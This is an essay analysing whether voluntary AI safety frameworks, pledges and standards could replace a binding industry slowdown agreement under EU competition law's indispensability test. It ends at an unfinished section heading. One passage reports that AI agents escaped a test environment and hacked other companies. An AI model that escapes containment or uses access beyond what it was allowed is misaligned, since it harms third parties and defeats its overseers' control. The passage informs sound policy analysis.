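# Voluntary AI safety commitments as less restrictive alternatives to binding agreements under EU competition law

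## The competition-law question and the voluntary arrangements at issue

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU's main rule on agreements between companies. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions. One is indispensability, which means that the companies could not reasonably have achieved the same benefits with less restriction. For the companies that build the most capable AI models, this condition raises the question of whether voluntary safety measures could achieve the same benefits as a binding agreement between them.

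Suppose several frontier AI companies (developers of general-purpose models that are among the most capable today) want to sign a contract promising one another that none of them will release a model above a stated capability until agreed safeguards work. A company that breaks the promise pays a penalty. The capability might be breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, and the safeguard could be a set of filters that outside testers have tried and failed to get around. Although none of the companies wants to raise prices and all of them believe the delay would make the public safer, a competition lawyer would still see the contract as an agreement among rivals to keep a product off the market.

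### Why a promise to hold back can fall under Article 101(1)

The Treaty's examples of prohibited agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise not to release a model plainly limits production. It may also limit technical development, since a company has less reason to build what it cannot sell. The European Commission, which enforces the rule, has punished collusion of this kind even where price played no part. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers were holding back something that would have helped the public, whereas the AI companies would be holding back something they think dangerous. That difference matters a great deal, but mostly when deciding whether the exception applies, because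 a good motive does not by itself take an agreement outside the prohibition.

Informal arrangements can also fall under Article 101(1), because it covers concerted practices, in which rivals knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without making a formal agreement. Voluntary pledges can therefore raise the same problem as a contract, depending on what the companies say to each other and what they do afterwards.

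Companies that rely on the exception must prove all four of its conditions:

1. The agreement produces real benefits, such as better products or technical progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of those benefits.
3. The agreement, and each restriction in it, is reasonably necessary to achieve them.
4. The agreement does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

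Voluntary measures bear on the third condition, because the contract is unnecessary if a softer measure would deliver the same safety. The fourth condition is also a real constraint in this industry, because there are so few companies at the frontier that a pact among most of them could leave customers with little choice.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, published an early study of how these rules apply to cooperation between AI companies. They examined fourteen proposed forms of cooperation, including information exchange, standard-setting, mutual monitoring and OpenAI's "assist clause", a promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to building highly autonomous AI first. They generally thought that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious competition concerns. They also explained that American companies cannot ignore the subject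 because EU law applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU, fines run up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and private damages claims can be larger still. The study focused on Article 101(1) and came two years before the first frontier company published a safety framework, so there was no record yet of voluntary measures to compare with a binding agreement.

Much of the later writing concerns the United States. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even where they would clearly do good. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame the lack of collaboration on their in-house lawyers' caution. If so, companies may be underusing even the lawful, less restrictive options, which would make those options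 look less effective than they are.

### First-mover disadvantage

A company that thinks its model is dangerous could hold it back without a contract. The usual reply is that the company would suffer a first-mover disadvantage, meaning a loss from taking on costs or delays that its rivals do not.

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready in June, and either model could help an amateur through the hard steps of making a pathogen. Adequate safeguards would take three more months. If A waits and B releases, business customers choosing a supplier that summer sign with B, and B spends their money on training its next model. A releases a safer product in September but has a smaller share of the market. The public has gained little, because anyone who wants help making a pathogen can get it from B. If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the public gets the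 protection of the safeguards.

The same example also raises a legal difficulty. A can tolerate a joint delay because its customers cannot switch to B, but competition law protects customers' freedom to switch to a rival.

People in the industry describe their own position in similar terms. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief that a slowdown may be needed, but also a belief that no single lab can risk slowing down alone. According to an essay in Lawfare, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if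 other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". This is a striking statement from a market leader, but it commits the company to little as long as nobody can verify a slowdown.

Economic theory gives the argument some support. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model companies that choose when to deploy a risky AI system, and compare their choices with those that would maximize their joint profit. They find that competition can lead companies to deploy too early when being first to market is an advantage, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But competition can also lead a company to deploy too late, because it may wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Somebody defending a binding agreement would therefore need to show which effect dominates for the AI systems in question.

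There are other reasons to require evidence of first-mover disadvantage. Safety can attract customers, in which case moving first is partly an advantage. Hua and Belfield called responsible development an essential parameter of competition, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long said that the company wants a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety. The disadvantage also varies enormously with the measure. Giving outside evaluators a desk and a laptop costs a company little, while delaying the release of a finished model for three months may cost it a great deal. The companies that claim the disadvantage also stand to gain from the restrictions they propose. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral, the leading European developer, and others accuse their US rivals of using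 safety concerns to entrench their dominance. These points do not refute the argument, but they mean that companies have to support it for each restriction they propose, with evidence of what acting alone would cost.

### The voluntary arrangements, and two ways they fail

Four kinds of voluntary arrangement already exist, and each is a candidate for the less restrictive alternative.

A safety framework is a policy that a company writes, publishes and can revise. It links levels of model capability to tests, safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

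In a joint public pledge, several companies announce the same promises together, usually at a government's invitation. Seven US companies did this at the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and more joined later. Among other things, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

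Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members share safety information, such as information about vulnerabilities and threats, and the Forum publishes technical practices. Each member still decides for itself what to release and when.

Standards work produces common technical specifications, such as a procedure for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so that results from different companies are comparable. Companies are asking for a larger role in this work. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want rapidly evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, to avoid a race to the bottom. The same push includes more coordination on the pace of development. An assessor should examine this coordination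 carefully, because a standard for when to release a model may in effect be a binding agreement, while a standard for how to test one leaves rivalry largely intact.

Any of these arrangements can fail through defection, which is failing to do what a commitment still in force requires, or through erosion, which is weakening a commitment by rewriting, narrowing or withdrawing it. If company A's published policy forbids releasing the June model before the safeguards pass their tests, releasing it anyway would be defection. A could instead amend the policy so that the prohibition starts just above the June model's level of capability, and then release the model. That would erode the commitment without breaking it, and the public would face the same risk.

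Defection and erosion call for different remedies. Outside inspection can catch defection, perhaps well enough that no contract is needed. It does little against erosion, because an inspector who compares a company's conduct with its rewritten policy will find that they match. A binding agreement can prevent erosion only if it also removes each company's freedom to change its commitments on its own, a further restriction that the companies would have to justify separately. Even then, the agreement can erode if all the companies agree to loosen it. Broken promises and rewritten ones therefore support different contracts, so anyone who argues for a contract because "voluntary commitments don't work" needs to specify which failure they mean.

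### Why the question became practical in September 2026

Until 2026 this was mostly a matter for scholars. On September 12 Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as its own risk staff and the freedom to publish their findings. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, describes this as a request for the government either to mediate safety conversations between competitors or to permit them within limits. Amodei's essay does not mention Europe, although EU law has since August 2025 required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them adversarially, mitigate systemic risks and report serious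 incidents.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said within a day that his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Defenders of voluntary measures could welcome this episode, since one company took a safety step alone and a rival copied it with no contract and no waiver. But two competitors had also publicly aligned their conduct. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint is built from the companies' public statements. Vanderpool, a Substack writer, reports that it also cites the July employees' statement, which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs are thus using the classic account of first-mover disadvantage as evidence of collusion. Their case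 rests on the Sherman Act, the American counterpart of Article 101(1), and does not bind anyone in Europe.

Europe has no equivalent waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only soft safe harbor it has since written for standards between competitors covers sustainability. Companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions, and defend that judgment if an authority or a court challenges it. The Commission can give informal guidance on novel questions, but its letters do not bind the courts. Companies must therefore compare an AI safety agreement with less restrictive alternatives before they sign it.

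The European Commission sent mixed signals that month. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on September 16 the Commission's president said the EU would convene AI labs to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development. Law360 summarized the view of Teresa Ribera, the executive vice-president in charge of competition, in its headline, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The article added that a senior US official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

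The remark about risk very probably comes from Ribera's speech at Fordham's annual conference in New York on September 17. The extract that the European Commission published does not contain the remark but is consistent with it. In the extract, Ribera called antitrust enforcement the "first line of defence" in keeping markets open, said that fast-moving digital markets also need rules set in advance, and named stopping large technology companies "from leveraging their dominance of the past into AI" as a key enforcement focus. Three days earlier, at an event reported in laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026), she had warned about the concentration of economic power and defended European regulation as a way to spot problems with AI quickly.

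On this evidence, she is more worried about a few dominant companies than about a safety pact as such, though it would be rash to infer a ruling from a headline. Still, the idea that competition mitigates risk bears on the first of the four conditions. If rivalry makes AI safer, say because customers can leave a careless supplier, then an agreement that dampens rivalry also removes some safety, and the companies can claim only the net gain as a benefit. Choi and colleagues' race to the bottom suggests instead that rivalry makes AI less safe. Both could be true of the same industry if competition rewards safety that customers can see but punishes delay that protects people who are not customers.

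An assessor therefore has to start with the legal test, because it settles what counts as an alternative and how closely it must match the agreement. The assessor then has to state the benefit precisely enough to tell whether a softer measure delivers it. "Safety" is too vague, but "no release above this capability before these safeguards work" is precise enough. Each voluntary arrangement can then be checked against that benefit and its own record. Finally, the assessor has to consider all the arrangements together, since companies can use several at once and a binding agreement has to improve on the combination.

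## What counts as a less restrictive alternative

The most detailed official account of indispensability is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), written when Article 101 was numbered Article 81. Paragraphs 73 to 82 set out a two-stage test. Companies have to show that their agreement as a whole is reasonably necessary for the benefits they claim, and then that each restriction in it is too. A safety contract between AI companies might include a ban on releasing models above a certain capability, a financial penalty for breach, a duty to share test results with the other signatories and a cap on computing power for training. The companies could show that the contract as a whole is reasonably necessary but fail to show that the cap is.

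### Necessity of the agreement, then of each restriction

At the first stage, the Commission asks whether the companies have another economically practicable and less restrictive way to get the same "efficiencies". These include better products as well as cheaper ones. One of the Commission's examples is a tire that does not collapse after a puncture. An alternative counts only if it is "realistic and attainable" in the market the companies face, so they do not have to rule out theoretical possibilities. The Commission also says it will not second-guess their business judgment. But if an alternative looks realistic and significantly less restrictive, the companies must explain and demonstrate why it would be significantly less efficient.

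A voluntary measure can therefore count as a less restrictive alternative to a contract without matching it exactly. Suppose the contract would stop 99 of every 100 dangerous releases and the companies' own safety frameworks would stop 97. That difference would hardly be significant if the benefit were a saving in transport costs. But with models that could help somebody make a pathogen, the companies can fairly reply that preventing the two extra releases is the whole reason for the contract. None of the Commission's examples in these paragraphs involves a rare and catastrophic harm, so the companies would have to make this argument without relying on them.

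The Commission looks at whether the companies could have used a less restrictive type of agreement, when that agreement would have delivered the benefits, and whether each company could have achieved them on its own. A technical standard due in two years is not an alternative for a model that is ready in June, though it may be one for a later model. Paragraph 74 compares the benefits with a particular clause to the benefits without it, so it is irrelevant that the companies would never have signed without the clause, as they sometimes argue.

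At the second stage the companies have to justify both the nature and the intensity of each restriction. A restriction is indispensable if removing it would eliminate or significantly reduce the benefits, or make them significantly less likely. The Commission gives the example of a soft-drinks producer that holds 40% of its market and ties many customers to it through five-year exclusive contracts and rebates for hitting purchase targets. The producer says that the contracts help it to predict demand and plan production. The Commission answers that the producer could get the same predictability by giving discounts on large orders, or on firm orders placed in advance. An AI company that wants to see its rivals' training plans to check their compliance should expect the same answer if an independent inspector could do the checking.

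The more restrictive the clause, the stricter the test. The Commission is unlikely to accept restrictions that it classes as hardcore, and it lists limits on output, along with price fixing and market sharing, among the agreements between competitors that restrict competition by object. A ban on releasing a model is a limit on output, so the AI companies could still rely on the exception in principle, but they would face a strict test. They get some help from paragraph 80, under which the assessment considers the structure of the market, the risks of the venture and the companies' incentives, and a restriction may be necessary to align those incentives. A penalty clause could qualify on this ground if each company is strongly tempted to release early.

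Some restrictions are indispensable only for a time, and the exception then lasts only for that time. If adequate safeguards take three months to build, the remaining nine months of a one-year ban need a separate justification. A short restriction is also easier to defend under the fourth condition, because the Commission has since accepted that competition may disappear temporarily if it later returns. An agreement is valid only while it meets all four conditions. A contract that was indispensable when the companies signed it could stop being so a year later if outside evaluators had learned to verify each company's conduct well enough for voluntary restraint to work. No authority would need to announce the change, so the companies would have to keep checking whether their contract still met the conditions.

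### Who has to prove what

Under Article 2 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU law on enforcing these rules, an authority or claimant that alleges a restriction of competition must prove it. Companies that invoke the exception must then prove that they meet its conditions, including indispensability. They need not refute every conceivable alternative, but if the other side points to a plausible one, they must answer with evidence.

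The EU's Court of Justice described the standard in its 2009 judgment in *GlaxoSmithKline*. The drug maker had charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines that they might export to other member states, and argued that the extra revenue would pay for research. The Court required the company to provide convincing arguments and evidence. It also held that such evidence can oblige the other side to respond, and that the company may meet its burden of proof if the other side does not respond adequately. The benefit must be sufficiently likely but need not be certain. This matters for AI because the main benefit of a safety agreement is avoiding a disaster.

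In *European Superleague Company* (2023), a case about the power of football's governing bodies to approve new competitions, the Court explained that judges must weigh the effects of the conduct against those of genuinely available alternatives, and ask whether a less restrictive one could achieve the same gains. They may not choose an alternative because it is more desirable if it is no less restrictive. A judge therefore could not decide a case simply on a preference for one model of AI governance over another.

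The Commission's promise not to second-guess business judgment protects companies only from the Commission, because the 2004 guidelines do not bind national courts. A customer who sues for damages can ask the court to examine the company's judgment more closely. A company should therefore keep records from the time of the decision, such as records of contracts it lost during an earlier safety delay, or internal papers showing that it cut testing short because a rival was about to release. Statements by executives that "nobody can slow down alone" are much weaker evidence, since the people making them would benefit from the agreement.

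### First-mover disadvantage in the 2023 guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) directly address first-mover disadvantage in a chapter on sustainability agreements between competitors. The Commission approved the text on June 1, 2023, and it entered into force a month later (Little, Berg and colleagues, 2023, *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*).

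AI safety fits this chapter awkwardly. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that the chapter covers goals such as labor rights, healthy food and animal welfare as well as the environment, so a company could try to argue that preventing mass casualties is a social goal too. Even if that argument succeeded, a release ban would fall outside the chapter's safe harbor, because agreements that limit the participants' output do not qualify as sustainability standards. But paragraphs 561 to 566 apply the general test for indispensability from 2004, and their reasoning is useful for AI by analogy.

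The Commission starts from the view that each company should decide for itself how to achieve a sustainability benefit, and that customers will reward good decisions. Where customers already want sustainable products, an agreement is generally not indispensable, although it may reach the goal faster or more cheaply. Where the law already imposes a duty on each company, an agreement is not indispensable for complying with it, because the legislator has decided that each company must comply individually. An agreement may still be indispensable if companies want a substantially higher standard than the legal one. An AI agreement that merely repeated the testing and risk-mitigation duties already in EU law would therefore not be indispensable.

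The Commission accepts that an agreement may be necessary "in an initial phase" to prevent free-riding on spending to promote a sustainable product, and it describes this as overcoming first-mover disadvantage. In its example, a company pays to teach consumers the merits of a new sustainable product, and competitors then sell their own versions to the consumers it persuaded.

The AI companies have a different problem. When company A holds back its June model and company B does not, B gains by serving the customers A has left unserved, not by using anything A paid for. The AI companies would do better to rely on the Commission's broader statement that market forces may fail to deliver a benefit because of negative externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the transaction. Most victims of a pathogen would not be the AI company's customers, and no customer's choice of supplier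 will fully reflect the victims' losses.

Even then, if an agreement forbids the companies to sell anything outside a label or standard, they must show why the label or standard alone would not be enough. The Commission also says that a common minimum is generally sufficient, which leaves each company free to do more.

Maarten Pieter Schinkel, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, thought the draft of this chapter was too generous. In *Response to the public consultation of the "draft revised Horizontal Guidelines"* (2022), he complained that supporters of sustainability agreements invoke first-mover disadvantage "time and again, and quite loosely", and that the draft did not define it either. The final text includes the example about consumer education but still does not define the term.

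Schinkel argues that a true first-mover disadvantage exists only if a company that invests cannot recover its costs, while its rivals benefit from the investment without paying. Those spillovers must be large enough that every company waits for another to go first. He finds it hard to think of even mildly convincing examples, because a company that leads usually gains a reputation that its followers lack. An AI company's restraint does help a rival in one respect, since a disaster caused by the company's model would bring regulation and public anger on both. Whether the rival's share of that benefit is large enough to explain why the company will not act alone is an empirical question that the AI companies have not publicly answered.

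Schinkel's deeper objection is that agreements tend to reduce the effort they are supposed to increase. Companies that compete on sustainability try to outdo each other, whereas companies allowed to agree on it share an interest in setting a low standard to save money. He doubts that members would use their freedom to exceed the standard, because they joined to avoid having to do more. Monitoring may even help them spot a member that does more than agreed. He reports that these results hold in models where customers will pay nothing for sustainability and where companies have some intrinsic motivation. For AI, the worry is that companies that promise to wait until "agreed safeguards" work will agree on safeguards that are easy to build.

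The legal reply is that the Commission's final guidelines, as Bird & Bird note, clarify that consumers' willingness to pay for sustainability does not by itself make an agreement dispensable, for instance where the agreement overcomes a first-mover disadvantage. The economic reply is that the timing of a release differs from the level of investment in greener production. If companies are in the race to deploy early that Choi and colleagues describe, they would wait longer if they acted together. This answers Schinkel only in part, because the most profitable delay for the companies may not be the best one for the public.

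The part of the objection that still holds is that companies need evidence, which any company relying on Article 101(3) has to provide anyway. Schinkel also suggests searching for alternatives as widely as authorities do in merger reviews, where they routinely ask whether a license between independent companies would bring the same gains. His examples include having an independent non-profit or a government agency run the scheme, so that competitors have less need to meet and exchange sensitive information. In an AI version, each company would sign a separate contract with the same outside evaluator and make no commitments to its rivals.

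### The washing-machine decision

The closest precedent is an agreement on washing machines that the European Commission exempted in its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000). The appliance makers' association, CECED, had submitted the agreement. Manufacturers with about 90% of the European Economic Area market, and later 95%, had agreed in 1997 to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. With a few exceptions, they would phase out classes E to G on the EU's A-to-G energy label after 1997 and class D after 1999. They also undertook to help cut their machines' average energy consumption to 0.24 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of laundry by the end of 2000, and to run information campaigns. An independent consultant would collect their data and report only the totals.

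The Commission found that the shared target did not restrict competition, because the manufacturers only had to contribute to it as far as possible and had no quotas or individual shares. It found that the production ban restricted competition by object. CECED said the manufacturers had felt bound by the spirit of the agreement since 1996, while they were still negotiating it. Before the agreement, a manufacturer could compete across all energy classes. Under it, those that already concentrated on the better classes knew that their rivals would no longer offer cheaper, less efficient machines. The ban removed 1,718 of the 2,730 models on sale in 1995, although the machines affected made up only 10–11% of sales in 1997.

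The manufacturers could say fairly precisely what an alternative would have to match, because their agreement was supposed to cut the energy use of new machines by 15–20% from 1994 levels. The Commission calculated that at the industry's pace from 1978 to 1994, a 20% improvement would take eight years instead of four. It then examined three substitutes for the ban.

A stricter industry-wide average could in theory have reduced pollution further, and it would have let a manufacturer sell some class D machines if it sold enough from class A. The Commission objected that retailers with bargaining power could concentrate their orders on the classes below C. A manufacturer might refuse to make those machines, but the Commission thought this would in practice amount to applying the ban. The manufacturers could also have brought retailers into the agreement, but that would have cost more to negotiate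 and monitor and might have been more restrictive.

This reasoning applies to AI companies if they can document similar pressure from their customers, such as large buyers who move to whichever company releases first. An average would also suit AI worse than it suits washing machines, because careful releases do not make up for a dangerous one in the way that efficient machines make up for an inefficient one. The decision is weakest on unilateral action, which the Commission dismissed in a sentence. A company that stops on its own can start again when it likes, and its rivals cannot tell whether it will, so its position differs from that of a company that has promised them it will stop. The decision offers almost no help in assessing the leading alternative for frontier AI, which is unilateral restraint under a published safety framework.

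**Information campaigns.** Buyers could already read a machine's efficiency on its label. The Commission observed that they still ignored costs that fell on others, so more information would not secure all of the environmental benefit. The planned campaigns were about how to use a machine economically, so they complemented the ban. The problem of costs to others is stronger for AI. Publishing the results of a pathogen test will not lead many customers to choose a safer model if its main advantage is to protect strangers. But disclosure may be a good alternative for harms that customers suffer themselves, since a bank that learns that one company's AI agents leak confidential data has a strong reason to buy from another.

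The EU eco-label rewarded the machines that did least harm to the environment, and classes A and B met its energy criteria. The agreement was meant to remove the worst machines, which the eco-label would have left on sale. A voluntary certificate for exceptionally safe AI models would have the same defect, since a careless company could sell its models without one. But AI companies could set the certificate at a minimum level and get business customers to insist on it. If they still wanted to defend a binding agreement, they could not then rely on the eco-label precedent and would need evidence that uncertified models still sell.

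The two industries also differ in larger ways. A shopper who could no longer buy a class E washing machine could buy a class C one the same day, and the Commission noted that the agreement did not directly reduce output. An AI release ban keeps the most capable product off the market until the safeguards are ready, with no replacement in the meantime, so it is a more severe restriction and calls for a stricter test. Efficiency was also easy to measure. The manufacturers used a number that the law already required them to print on a label, while AI companies would rely on capability tests whose results depend on who runs them and how.

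Companies outside the agreement also matter differently in AI. The Commission found that the agreement did not eliminate competition, partly because other manufacturers could still sell inefficient machines. Those sales reduced the benefit only slightly, since an agreement covering 95% of the market brings roughly 95% of the energy savings. In AI, a single capable developer outside the agreement could supply the dangerous capability to everyone. An outsider whose competition helps the agreement meet the fourth condition may therefore eliminate the benefit that the companies claim under the first.

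Schinkel mentions the CECED machines as an example of what can go wrong. Companies usually agree to phase out cheap products, and without them the remaining products face less pressure on price. The Commission had expected cheaper models to become more expensive, but it thought that prices in classes A and B might fall as manufacturers competed harder on other features. It also calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. AI customers would get no comparable savings from a delayed model.

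### When an authority prefers to wait

The Dutch competition authority was stricter in June 2023. Food retailers wanted to agree on a common charge for disposable plastic packaging, and the authority concluded that fixing the charge together did not seem necessary for sustainability. According to Bird & Bird, it advised the retailers' association to wait and see how businesses used their freedom to set their own prices for plastic cups and containers. National legislators might introduce minimum prices later.

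The Dutch retailers wanted to fix a price, which is among the most serious restrictions competitors can agree on, whereas the appliance makers wanted to remove a product characteristic and continued to compete on price. The Commission also had more evidence, with sixteen years of data on how fast washing machines improved without an agreement, while the Dutch authority had not yet seen how individual pricing would work.

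On this view, companies should normally try the milder measure before asking for the stronger one. Frontier AI companies have published safety frameworks since 2023, so an authority now has evidence of how individual action works out. Waiting is easier to justify for plastic cups, where a year of excess waste does limited harm. If the feared harm is large and irreversible, it may happen before the voluntary measure has been shown to fail. The companies could use this argument, but they would need to show that the danger is near enough to matter during the trial period. Otherwise the argument would justify skipping the milder measure in every case.

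### Self-assessment and informal guidance

The appliance makers could submit their agreement to the Commission and receive an exemption, and theirs ran until the end of 2001. Self-assessment replaced that system in May 2004, and an agreement that meets the four conditions is now valid without a prior decision. Constantin, reporting on Amodei's request for an American waiver, concluded that Europe "has nobody to ask".

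Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to formally clear an agreement by declaring the prohibition inapplicable to it when the EU's public interest requires this. But the Commission can do so only on its own initiative, and it never did in the regulation's first twenty years.

Companies can, however, ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter on "novel or unresolved questions" under a notice it revised in 2022. An AI safety agreement would surely raise such questions. Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025) reports that the Commission issued its first two letters under the revised notice on July 9, 2025. One went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment jointly with others. The other went to car makers that wanted to negotiate together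 for licenses to patented technology. The Commission can also move quickly in an emergency. In April 2020, weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, it sent a comfort letter to drug manufacturers that wanted to coordinate the supply of scarce hospital medicines.

National authorities are another option. Slaughter and May's *EC issues guidance on sustainability agreement to reduce CO2 emissions* mentions similar letters from several of them, including the Dutch authority. The German authority cleared the car makers' plan in June 2024, according to Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory*.

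The letters fall far short of a waiver because they bind no one and give no immunity (Paul Hastings, *Is coordination between competitors sustainable under EU antitrust law*). The 2025 letters also dealt with much milder arrangements than a release ban. Both concerned open, voluntary purchasing or negotiating schemes (Freshfields, *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*), and neither group proposed to withhold a finished product from customers. AI companies that asked about a release ban could easily receive a refusal, or a letter with so many conditions that their lawyers would still advise against signing. They would have a better chance with a narrower question, such as whether they may all appoint the same evaluator and let it tell each of them when the others have passed a test.

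To ask for clearance, the companies would have to describe the agreement, the benefit and the alternatives they had considered, which they must do anyway for their own assessment. Constantin's article is more accurate in its subheading, which says that Brussels has not granted this kind of clearance since 2004 "and nobody has asked it to".

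## The binding agreements proposed and the benefits an alternative must match

Almost any safety measure a frontier AI company takes, such as publishing test results or holding back a model for three months, makes AI somewhat safer. If companies told a court that the benefit of their contract was "safety", the court could not tell whether publication might replace the delay. A customer suing for damages could argue that any voluntary measure also makes AI safer, and the companies could reply, with as much justification, that nothing makes AI as safe as a ban. The washing-machine manufacturers avoided this problem by claiming a measurable cut in energy use.

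Companies can also define the benefit too narrowly. If they define it as every signatory owing the others a duty to wait, only a contract can provide it, and the comparison is circular. Defining the benefit as "no release above this capability before these safeguards work" avoids both mistakes, because a law or several separate decisions could produce the same result.

### The restrictions under discussion in 2026

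The main proposals of 2026 describe desired outcomes, but none is a draft contract. They often don't specify who would promise what to whom, so an assessor has to work out which restrictions a contract would need.

The mildest proposed agreement would require minimum safeguards before release. In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries set common safety standards. He explained that pacing means taking enough time to align models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and letting outside evaluators confirm this. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier companies. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), the law would require testing by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block both releases and internal training. A contract for minimum safeguards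 would delay only companies whose safeguards were not ready. A company that finished its safeguards in a month could release in a month, so companies would still compete to build good safeguards quickly.

Amodei's November essay also proposes a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better AI models with little or no human guidance. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which applies only to research meant to make future models more capable. Customers could buy the new model during the wait, so a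 contract with this clause would restrict technical development but not current output. The companies would struggle to police the clause because the forbidden use takes place inside each company.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540 days. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the older models.

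Under a conditional pause, companies continue their work until a specified event occurs, then stop. Felstead lists this as one form that collaboration between AI companies could take, citing *Coordinated pausing* (2023) by Alaga and Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, which also pause related work. The developers resume when adequate precautions are ready. One version of the scheme relies on public pressure alone, while others use an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty. The public-pressure version is voluntary and is an obvious alternative to a pausing contract.

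Such a contract would be severe because company B would have to stop when company A's model failed. The companies could justify that only if B's model probably had the same flaw. There is some evidence that it would. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. However, OpenAI paused its own model training after the incident without a contract requiring it to.

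Anthropic has also been ambivalent about pauses. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) described the same statement as a call for a global agreement to pause or slow down temporarily. By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Companies defending a contract to pause would have to explain why he was wrong, or why a short pause in one line of research is different.

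The most ambitious proposal is a shared capability limit, which Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put forward on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a fixed threshold would stop something. But companies that can move a limit can also weaken it, and they cannot claim the benefit of thresholds they have not yet set.

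OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and perplexity (or, equivalently, pretraining loss) measures how badly they do so. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record on this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that it should inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own curve and a list of drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes. Loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code. Companies can also shift the number by changing how they train or test. A cap based on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

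Lower loss does not always mean higher capability, which is a problem for a limit based on loss alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a general capability index (137 against 149). A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model, so companies could hardly show that the limit was necessary to contain o3. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not the loss values, and a common limit would currently mean something different at each company. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

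### Private agreements and proposed laws

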